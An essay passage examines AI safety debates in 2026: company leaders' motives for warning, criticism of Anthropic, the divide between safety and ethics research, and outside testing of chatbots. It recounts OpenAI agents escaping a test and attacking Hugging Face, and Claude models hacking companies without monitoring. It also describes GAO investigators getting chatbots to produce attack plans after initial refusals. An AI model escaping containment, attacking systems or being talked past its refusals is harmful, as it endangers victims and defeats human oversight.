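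In early September 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that he had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI and accused both of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety. He left about ten weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when most employees had a good reason to stay. He also gained from the warning, because it made him well known. But few people would give up a research job at a leading company to give a warning they didn't believe.

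A few days later, Amodei (2026) published his own warning, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He gave two reasons. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. On 23 September he and Altman repeated their warnings to the United Nations Security Council.

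Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the council that the company leaders were saying in stark terms that the world could not leave safety to them. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes him as adding, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." The American science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed any new global body. President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a hoax meant to help China, and David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

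ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, asked what the companies had to gain. It pointed to the American elections in November and to the companies' hopes of raising money on the stock market. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk is also more comfortable for the companies than talk of military AI that already kills people. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for years. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

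Anthropic's reply is weaker than it seems. Someone who has warned every year would probably have warned this year too, so another warning adds little. Amodei's change of position is more informative. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but that it now made sense.

Amodei's warning contained three claims, and his interests affect the credibility of each differently. The first was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei gained from drawing attention to a competitor's failure, but the claim doesn't depend on his word, because Hugging Face had disclosed the attack in July and OpenAI had admitted that the agents were its own.

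The companies' admissions are some of the best evidence in the dispute, because a company has little reason to invent facts that make it look careless. OpenAI said it had deliberately left safeguards off during the test. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies. Gioino (2026) gathers these statements in *'We can't trust them completely'*. OpenAI's admission deserves a bit less credit than Anthropic's because the victim had already spoken, and a company that expects to be found out loses less by confessing.

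Gioino's title quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who was talking about companies' claims about the safety of their models. Chan had just published a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders on AI speeding up its own development. He evidently thought people at these companies could contribute to an argument about danger, even though he would not take their word that a model was safe. That makes sense, since a developer has a more obvious motive to exaggerate safety than danger.

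Amodei's second claim, the forecast about the internet, rests much more on his judgement, so it is fair to ask what else might have led him to make it. One suggestion is that warnings attract investors by implying that the product is powerful. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic's prospectus, the document describing the company to potential shareholders, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors still bought more than $81 billion of shares. But the warning is poor evidence about either the danger or the motive, because American companies list every serious risk they can think of. Investors can sue them for leaving one out.

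The third claim was Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside each company, have companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and coordinate with China. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political communication scholar Dave Karpf argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, though he thinks Amodei is sincere. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and that the company already did much of the testing he wanted governments to require of everyone. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares.

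Karpf rightly applies the argument from motive to the choice of rule, because many rules could reduce a danger and a company will naturally notice the ones that suit it. Amodei himself wrote that developers would not lose their commercial advantage under coordinated pacing. That makes the plan more likely to happen, but it also means that he gave up little by proposing it. A rule that helps Anthropic could still help everyone else, so critics have to compare it with the alternatives. Karpf does some of this by noting that bank supervision works only because the government requires banks to admit supervisors.

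### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS issued a statement against the company, whose leaders had signed CAIS's 2023 warning. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it within a week, according to the CAIS newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

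The signers disagree about much else. Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Other signers include Tegmark, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the novelist Joanne Harris, and Rumman Chowdhury, who is known for her work on algorithmic bias.

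Anthropic could point to a possible motive for many of these people. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, distributes free models that compete with Claude. Mary Rasenberger leads the Authors Guild, whose members object to AI companies using their books. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, became a safety adviser to xAI in 2023 for a salary of one dollar. But Anthropic would need a different explanation for almost every person, and many of the professors have no visible stake. The length of the list is not strong evidence either, because winning a Fields Medal does not give someone knowledge of what Anthropic's lobbyists have been doing.

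CAIS gave three grounds, which Constantin (2026) sets out in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage. In February it dropped its promises to pause development on its own. It also lobbied to weaken safety bills.

Readers can check the second charge without knowing anyone's motives, by comparing the old and new versions of Anthropic's policy. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, summarised the old promise as a commitment to stop building tools if Anthropic thought they had outgrown its ability to control them. Her colleague Heidy Khlaaf says the company is now dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used in its marketing. The policy documents confirm that the promise changed, but not that it was always a veneer.

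The charge about lobbying depends partly on a draft bill that leaked in October. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company eventually wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it. In a later post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, but he wasn't sure it was better than nothing because it would have overridden so many state laws. This criticism of the text holds even if Anthropic's lobbyists meant well.

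The first charge, hypocrisy, does not count against the warning. A doctor who smokes can still be right that cigarettes are harmful. Many of the safety researchers who signed find Anthropic's conduct so alarming because they accept its warning.

Hypocrisy can be evidence that someone doesn't believe what they say. Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that people who take it upon themselves to build superintelligence must do everything they can to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to. He thinks Anthropic's leaders have not. But someone who believed that AI was deadly and that others would build it anyway might also join the race, hoping to build it more safely. Joining the race is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Sincerity also wouldn't show that their warnings are right, since sincere people are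 often wrong.

An Anthropic spokesperson gave Nolan the company's usual defence, that it wants to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can also succeed commercially. That reply did not address the February change or the lobbying. Amodei (2026) develops the defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead and that leading also speeds up the field. He also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, though often disappointed in the company, agrees that it has done some good things that required substantial sacrifices. Such sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than essays are, and Anthropic could strengthen its case by publishing what it gave up each time.

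Some critics now deny that Anthropic has standing to represent safety research. "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community," the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Nolan. Adler has co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, so he may have an interest in who speaks for the field. He is still right, because no one elected Anthropic to speak for safety researchers, and many of them had just signed a statement against it.

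### Donors and subpoenas

Opponents of AI safety have also questioned its funding. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the billionaire Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for a programme that placed AI policy advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic. Critics concluded that he was paying to draw attention to extinction risk and to promote rules that might benefit his investment. The programme's organisers denied that funders directed the advisers' work.

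Open Philanthropy also gave millions of dollars to CAIS, which later tried to turn the public against Anthropic just before its share sale. If Moskovitz's money was meant to protect his investment, it failed. AI ethics researchers also rely on donors. After leaving Google, Gebru founded her own research institute with money from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, among others.

The argument about donors is stronger when it doesn't accuse anyone of taking orders. A foundation chooses groups that already share its worries, and its money helps them publish more and meet more politicians. Each group may be honest, but legislators who hear from ten of them may think that all ten reached the same conclusion independently. So legislators should know who funds a group, even when its arguments are good.

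OpenAI said it was looking for this kind of hidden connection when it sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. This was in 2025, when Musk was suing the company over its plan to restructure. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small group that supported a California AI safety bill, said a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to his home. It asked for his private messages about the bill. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI wanted to know about everyone with whom he had discussed its restructuring, including journalists and former employees.

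Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side of the case and that the company wanted to know who was funding its critics. Calvin and Johnston both said that Musk did not fund them. It was reasonable to ask about funding, because if Musk had paid all seven groups, a judge would have been hearing one competitor's view from all of them. But OpenAI needed a list of donors to answer that question, not messages about a state bill. A small charity that has to hire lawyers may also hesitate to criticise the company again.

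Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not "seem great" and that saying so might endanger his career. Of the comments in this dispute, his comes closest to the third row of the table. Given the risk to his career, he would have been unlikely to say this if he had thought the subpoenas were routine.

### The charge of eugenics

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres look beyond donors to the history of seven movements. TESCREAL is an acronym for these movements, which run from transhumanism, which wants to use technology to improve human bodies and minds, to effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements share members, money and ideas, and that together they created the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. They place both the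 people who promise utopia and the people who fear extinction in the bundle.

They then trace the bundle to eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. They also cite more recent evidence, including a racist email that the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in the 1990s and apologised for in 2023. Bostrom's work did much to start the study of existential risk. They conclude that the quest for AGI continues the eugenicists' search for superior beings, and that developers should build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test properly.

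In 2023, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had compared an earlier form of the argument to a conspiracy theory. They pointed to a left-wing tradition of transhumanism that defends individual choice, whereas eugenicists often used state coercion. The writer Ozy Brennan objected in *Asterisk* magazine that the seven movements do not form a single ideology. Many people who worry about AI, such as Bengio, came to the subject from computer science without joining any of these movements.

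Even an accurate history of the ideas behind these warnings would not show that AI is safe. Ronald Fisher, who did much to establish tests of statistical significance, was a committed eugenicist. ProPublica used such a test to look for racial bias in COMPAS, and Fisher's politics do not invalidate the result. Likewise, Huxley's views have no bearing on whether a group of agents can escape from a test.

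The history of eugenics matters more to arguments about value. Eugenicists asked living people to make sacrifices for a better stock of humans, with terrible results. That is a good reason to examine closely any proposal to accept harm to people alive today for the sake of enhanced beings in the distant future. It doesn't justify refusing to hear a warning from someone who has made no such proposal.

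Torres, listed as an "Anti-TESCREAL Activist", signed the November statement alongside Soares and Tegmark. Apparently, people can condemn a movement's origins and still join its members in a complaint they agree with.

### When motive is evidence

A speaker's interests matter most when listeners have to rely on the speaker's word. Nobody outside Anthropic can fully check why the company thinks a group of agents could take over the internet within a year, so readers can sensibly ask whether Amodei would have said this regardless of the evidence. The speaker's motive matters much less once the logs of an incident or the text of a bill are public, though it can still help readers decide where to look for omissions. Someone who knew that Amazon sold Rekognition to the police would have looked first for the error rate for dark-skinned women, which Amazon had left out.

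Critics who could check a claim but discuss the speaker instead are avoiding the claim. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the French developer Mistral objected to a critical report on AI companies' safety, saying that the report's approach penalised open-source models like Mistral's own. The complaint serves Mistral's business, but a critic who mentions only that has not answered it, because whether it is true depends on how the report scored those models.

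People also tend to notice motives on only one side. Sacks suspects the motives of the donors behind warnings, but he is a venture capitalist, and investors can lose money when governments slow AI down. By his own standard, his dismissal of the warnings would count for as little as they do. Suspicion of motives therefore favors neither side, and readers can still examine the evidence about the models.

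If the argument from motive disqualifies everyone, it no longer depends on the facts. Company leaders have shares to sell, employees who resign get attention, nonprofits have donors, and academics want grants. Anyone who rejects Amodei, Coxon, CAIS and Bengio in turn for these reasons should be able to name someone whose warning they would answer.

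## Who decides what counts as a safety problem

A company can dismiss a challenge as not being about safety, without questioning the challenger's motives. Suppose a researcher finds that a chatbot gives Black users worse advice about housing than white users. The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the test results that would oblige them to add protections or hold back a model. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reports that most of these frameworks cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, but set no threshold for racial discrimination. Under such a framework, the company would owe the researcher no response even if the finding were correct.

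Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. Nvidia's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee, while Cohere's covers discriminatory results of ordinary use. Other companies may deal with discrimination under separate policies, so its absence from their frameworks doesn't prove that they neglect it.

The International AI Safety Report, a research review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, has also narrowed its subject. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) limited the second edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most advanced AI capabilities, and kept sections on jobs and human autonomy. They explained that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including a United Nations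 scientific panel, consider the wider issues.

These decisions could reflect a sensible division of labour between AI safety and AI ethics. They could also mean that the people with the most influence over the word "safety" are using it to exclude harms that fall mainly on others. Researchers have recently tried to measure how far apart the two fields are, but many of their results fit both explanations.

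### How newcomers learn what matters

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that the AI safety community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. On their account, someone who starts by reading a forum about extinction can get career advice, enter a competition and find a job among people who already agree that extinction is the most important problem. Members then carry that view into companies, universities and policy organisations.

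A study like this can show how newcomers learn what counts as a safety problem. But hardly anyone has studied AI ethics researchers in the same way, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, so it can't show that safety researchers are unusual in learning this from each other. Ethics researchers also have their own conferences, funders and shared reading.

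*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a 2026 sociology conference paper, describes a more open community. It uses published experiments, collaboration networks and job advertisements to argue that AI safety is a "trading zone" between universities, companies, non-profits and governments. Researchers with credentials in more than one of these sectors connect them, and nobody has yet settled what the work consists of. Outsiders may therefore have more chance to change the meaning of safety than Ahmed's account suggests. But people harmed by AI systems have no obvious place in this trading zone unless a non-profit represents them.

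### Who writes with whom

Co-authorship is a rough measure of how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on safety and ethics from 12 conferences. They sorted the papers using keywords and a language model, then linked co-authors. About 83% of the links joined people in the same field.

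They also concluded that contact between the fields depends on very few people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors connecting safety researchers with ethics researchers, and 58% of those chains ran through the best-connected 1% of authors. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration would therefore exist without any divide between the fields, because a few authors are very well connected. Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduced the top 1%'s share to zero with both the real and the shuffled labels.

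Co-authorship distances are better evidence of a divide. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. The gap is real but modest. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had published work that matched keywords from both fields, so the two communities are not closed to each other.

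### Who answers whom

Because researchers can read and argue with each other without writing a paper together, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also examined what papers say about the other field. The 3,555 papers they examined include every paper from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018, along with safety papers and preprints from sources that include 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it engages with the other field and one for how far it combines the two fields' concerns. They used these scores to sort the papers into four groups.

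| Group | Engages with the other field | Combines both fields' concerns | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little or not at all | Little or not at all | 96% | 95% |
| Radical confrontation | Yes | Little or not at all | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Little or not at all | Yes | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Of the papers, 95.4% were disengaged, while 59 papers were bridging and 32 were confrontational. AI ethics accounted for 26 of the confrontational papers, some of which argued that fears of losing control assume abilities that AI systems in use often lack. This doesn't show that ethics researchers are excluding others, because people who think they have been excluded have more reason to attack.

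"Disengagement" is a misleading name for the largest group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper could qualify just by not mentioning the other field. Someone writing about how a robot can explore a room safely has no particular reason to discuss fairness in lending. About 40% of safety papers and 25% of ethics papers do mention the other field, at least in passing.

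The count of 59 bridging papers is uncertain too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model by scoring 272 papers themselves, including 100 that it had classified as disengaged. Their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are not an independent check. The model put about 3,370 papers in the disengaged group. If it missed bridging in only 2% of them, correcting the error would add 67 papers and more than double the total.

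They also left out self-described sociotechnical AI safety work, although they consider it a natural place to look for bridges. Correcting all of this would raise the number, but almost certainly not enough to make bridging common.

Papers that bridge the fields often discuss whose values an AI system should follow. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making models robust against attack, which about a fifth of the disengaged papers address. This is a gap even for someone who favours a division of labour, because protections against attack can affect groups of users differently.

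### Eight papers out of 2,182

Silva and Oduro asked whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, slightly above the 6.0% for ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, six of them only as a detail of a dataset. None named Black or African-diaspora communities.

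Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their finding that race research belongs to ethics is "partly true by construction". They told the models to count a paper as safety if it was about aligning, understanding or securing highly capable AI against misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. Social bias in language models counted as ethics unless the paper treated it mainly as a frontier-safety problem, so a paper about a racist chatbot would usually have been classified as ethics. They chose this narrow definition of safety because companies use it in their frameworks.

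They therefore made three checks that they consider independent of the labels:

- They counted safety papers that mention race at all, even in passing. This is less independent than they suggest, because the labels determined which papers were safety papers. The comparison is still informative, since about 10% of ethics papers mentioned race and only 0.4% of safety papers did.
- They looked at the words authors used for racial harm. Of 254 papers focused on race, three described the harm in safety terms. Authors choose their own words, so this is better evidence, but it is hard to write about racial discrimination without words like "bias" that belong to ethics. An abstract that used both vocabularies would have counted among the three.
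- They looked at where the 254 papers appeared. The three ethics conferences published 55% of them, though they published only 2.5% of all the papers. This doesn't depend on anyone's definition of safety. It also doesn't show whether other conferences rejected such papers or never received them.

A second language model, from a different developer, agreed with the first on 98% of decisions about whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics. When the two models disagreed on a label that mattered to the findings, one author reviewed the paper and chose the original label 73% of the time. That review couldn't catch mistakes both models made. A paper that discusses race only in its main text also would not have counted.

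Roytburg and Miller classified 4,317 of the same papers as Silva and Oduro. Silva and Oduro gave the ethics label to 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled ethics, but gave the safety label to only 27% of those labeled safety. They put most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning. The two teams thus largely agreed about what counts as ethics but disagreed about what counts as safety. Under Roytburg and Miller's wider definition of safety, both the growth of safety research and the share of it that mentions race could look different.

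Silva and Oduro explain their results using the work of the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he were all of humanity. They conclude that whether a harm counts as a catastrophe or mere bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is.

Their counts can't establish this, because the study didn't compare equally severe harms to different groups. The conference papers also rarely dealt with catastrophes. Only 28 safety papers were mainly about dangerous capabilities, scheming, controlling AI systems or biological risk, and only one of those was mainly about biological risk. Much of the research on AI and biological weapons appears in preprints and company reports, which the study left out. More than a third of the safety papers were about interpretability, the study of how models work inside, and their abstracts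 rarely mention harm to anyone. Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts, but the study did not count a reference to catastrophic risk alone as a mention of harm.

A handful of papers in the collection support the charge of exclusion better than the totals do. They found that toxic-language filters and alignment training, which developers introduced to make AI safer, harmed people from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. Someone who objects when a filter blocks their ordinary speech as toxic is objecting to a safety measure, so it is a poor answer to say that their complaint isn't about safety.

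### Choosing the experts

Another way to find out which problems matter is to ask experts, but someone has to decide who is an expert. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's reasons between rounds. The 272 participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk. Severin Field's respondents were a different group, few of whom worked on AI safety.

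Of the 211 participants whose region is reported, 79% were from Europe or North America, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. Of the 227 whose employers are known, 102 worked for universities, 54 for other research organisations, 12 for governments, and nine for frontier AI companies. The table doesn't list civil-society groups separately.

The experts considered 24 risks over five years. Assuming that nobody added new protections, they gave the highest severity scores to:

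- AI systems with dangerous capabilities
- competition between developers or states
- weapons and cyberattacks
- concentration of power
- false information

The five average scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, so their order means little. When each expert named three main concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by concentration of power with 24% and disinformation with 22%. Researchers from AI safety alone or AI ethics alone would probably not have chosen these three. The experts chose from a list that combined 74 earlier ones, and they could rank concentration of power beside weapons without first agreeing whether it was a safety problem.

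The experts thought AI users and the wider public were the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but the study didn't ask the public. Few members of Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients would have met the entry requirements. The results reflect the views of people who work on AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues warn that those who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than other experts. Participants also rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about, and just 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm.

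The International AI Safety Report chose its reviewers differently. Bengio and colleagues thank about 30 civil-society organisations and 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for reviewing the 2026 edition. The civil-society list ranges from Algorithm Audit, a Dutch group that examines algorithms for bias, to SaferAI, which concentrates on the risks of advanced models. Oddly, it also includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry. The list includes no trade union, patients' association or organisation of welfare claimants. It doesn't show what the reviewers said, and the writers could decide which comments to accept.

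At least six of the report's writers also co-authored the Delphi study, and many of that study's authors took part in it as experts. If the two documents agree about which risks matter, some of that agreement comes from the same people contributing to both.

In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found through AI conferences. Among the public, 56% were very or extremely concerned about job losses, compared with 25% of the experts. In both groups, 55% were that concerned about biased decisions by AI. Letting experts like these set priorities without the public would therefore probably lower the priority of job losses more than that of bias. The survey can't show which group was right about jobs, and both answered before the AI advances of the past two years.

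### Do extinction stories distract people?

Critics of the 2023 open letters said that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms already happening. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. They also describe an opposing complaint from engineers, who say that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for them to know what to change in a model.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI. Some saw headlines about catastrophe, and others saw headlines about present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. People worried more about present harms than about catastrophe,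 whichever headlines they read.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which each new worry displaces an old one. But the experiment covers only the immediate effect of a few headlines on ordinary readers. People can add a worry without giving one up, whereas foundations have limited money and legislatures have limited time to debate AI, and an experiment on readers can't show how that money and time get divided.

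Publication counts offer a partial check on whether safety research has drawn resources away from ethics. Silva and Oduro found that the number of ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and that their share of all papers stayed between 5% and 7% while safety research grew. If safety had been taking researchers from ethics on a large scale, that share should have fallen. It did fall at the machine-learning and language conferences, to 4.2%. Paper counts also can't show whether ethics would have grown faster if safety had attracted less money.

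### How wide should "safety" be?

Some people object that "safety" already covers too much. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) compares how people use the word about AI with its meaning in safety science, the study of accidents and how to prevent them. "Concept creep" is a term from psychology for the gradual widening of words for harm. In AI, "safety" has spread to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and to milder ones, such as effects on mental wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli see both benefits and drawbacks, and don't say whether the change is an improvement overall.

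Defining safety broadly makes safety claims hard to test. If a safe chatbot must be fair, protect privacy, tell the truth, be good for the climate and give terrorists no useful help, no single evaluator can check it, and a buyer learns very little from a failing grade. Common Sense Media faulted ChatGPT both for missing crises and for letting teenagers leave Study mode early. A parent who hears only that the product is unsafe can't tell which of these to worry about.

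Governments have founded AI safety institutes, and companies have promised to hold back models that fail safety tests, but few comparable promises exist for fairness. A group that wants a company to act therefore has good reason to widen "safety" to cover its complaint, and it would lose leverage if others refused to use the term that way.

Human extinction and systemic injustice are equally new concerns for safety science. A researcher who excludes discrimination because "safety" didn't traditionally include it would therefore have to explain why a hypothetical AI takeover belongs. The better argument for a narrow definition is practical, since preventing a cyberattack and preventing biased lending require different skills.

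Classifying every harm as a "safety" problem could also disappoint the people who ask for it. Silva and Oduro warn against reading their results as a case for absorbing research on race into safety "on safety's existing terms". A safety laboratory might reduce racism to a score on a benchmark and stop there. More specific terms would avoid some of this trouble. A company could promise to withhold a model for causing "discrimination in housing" or for "help with biological weapons" without anyone having to decide whether both are safety problems.

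### Division of labour or exclusion

Specialisation explains much of the distance between the fields. Few people would expect a computer security specialist to write about welfare fraud. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bringing the fields together on shared problems, but they accept that separate communities can preserve different ways of thinking, and that ignoring the dispute lets researchers get on with technical work.

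Specialisation works less well when one group's solution creates a problem for another, as with the filters that penalise African American English. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also cite a mathematical proof that making a system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. If separate teams handle robustness and privacy, each may meet its own target while making the other's harder to meet.

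Research standards can also exclude a subject without anyone intending it. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Compared with researchers who study AI's place in society, technical researchers saw less advantage in studying people over testing models automatically. They also collaborated least with other disciplines. One thought that others might see interviews and similar evidence as "easier to manipulate" than numbers.

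This matters for discrimination because much of the evidence for it comes from people and from systems in use. Among the papers in Silva and Oduro's collection that named Black communities, 21% used evidence from participants and 19% used evidence from deployed systems, compared with about 1% each for safety papers. A field that mostly trusts automated tests will tend to miss harms documented in other ways, even if nobody in it objects to studying discrimination.

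Prejudice about methods is only part of the explanation. Researchers of every kind told Bo and colleagues that they would value doing more research with people, and named lack of time as the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of money. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs under $1,000, while another had lost the funding for a $300,000 human study. Bo and colleagues recruited survey respondents mainly from a conference meant to bring the fields together, so they probably missed the researchers least interested in each other's work.

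None of these studies observed anyone rejecting a challenge. Separate conferences and few shared authors could result from exclusion or from a friendly division of labour. A better test would be to send a safety funder matched proposals to study the same faulty filter that differ only in whether they describe the fault as a weakness in the model or as discrimination. If reviewers preferred the first description, the label would be affecting their judgement.

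For now, the charge of exclusion is more convincing against institutions than against researchers. A scientist who studies only cyberattacks doesn't stop anyone else from studying bias, but a company that promises to act only on certain dangers affects people whose complaints fall outside its list, because they can't make the promise themselves.

A narrow list of safety problems is defensible if somebody else has to deal with whatever it leaves out. Bengio and colleagues at least name a United Nations panel that considers bias and privacy, although a scientific panel can't make a company change its product. Nvidia's ethics committee comes closer to meeting this condition because it has to review the cases that reach it. The researcher who found the faulty housing advice needs to know who at the company must answer, and a company that can't name anyone has used its definition of a safety problem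 to avoid answering.

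## Who is allowed to test the systems

The researcher who found that a chatbot gives Black users worse advice about housing needed only an account and patience. With that access, the researcher could not learn how many people had received the bad advice, what in the training had caused it, or whether the company already knew. People can challenge only what they can observe, and the company decides who can observe most of what happens inside an AI system.

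Outsiders have roughly four levels of access. Anyone can use a public product. Outsiders can also test it in ways that may break its terms of service. Researchers can sometimes see more by agreement with the company. Since the autumn of 2026, a few evaluators have also worked inside AI companies, in the best case with access close to an employee's.

### Testing as a customer

An ordinary account is enough for many challenges. Common Sense Media's institute tested ChatGPT for Teens this way, and the researchers who audited face-analysis programs were also customers. Testing is easier still when a developer publishes a model for download, because testers can run their own copy without an account that the developer could close.

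The evaluator METR has mostly relied on cooperation from AI developers. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since 2023. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them, all about models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three had no company involvement and covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download.

Public bodies can also test AI systems without permission. In the spring of 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok through ordinary subscriber accounts. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that the tests produced viable attack plans. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes the two scenarios, an attack on an electrical grid and one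 involving an explosive.

Brinsa (2026) writes in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that all four chatbots refused at first, and GAO did not publish how its investigators got further. GAO consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies, but safety and time constraints kept it from verifying every step of the plans. It also did not say which product gave which result, so nobody can use the report to choose the safest chatbot.

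The companies said they had changed their products since the tests. OpenAI also reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that only three fell short of its current policy. But OpenAI graded each answer separately, while GAO judged what a person would have after all of them. Both assessments could be correct, but GAO's is closer to what worries the public.

A company has little to gain from punishing congressional investigators for testing its AI systems, but a graduate student who ran similar tests could lose their account halfway through the research and might worry about being sued.

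### When the company objects

AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid users to get around safeguards or collect data automatically, but a serious test may require either. Breaking such terms is not usually a crime in the United States. In 2020, in a case brought by academics who wanted to use fictitious accounts to test job websites for discrimination, a federal judge in Washington ruled that the main computer-crime law did not cover breaches of a website's terms. A company can still close accounts or sue for breach of contract.

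In 2020, researchers at New York University started the Ad Observatory, which asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. The researchers wanted to know whom advertisers were targeting, which Facebook's public ad archive did not fully show. Facebook told them to stop, and in August 2021 disabled their accounts.

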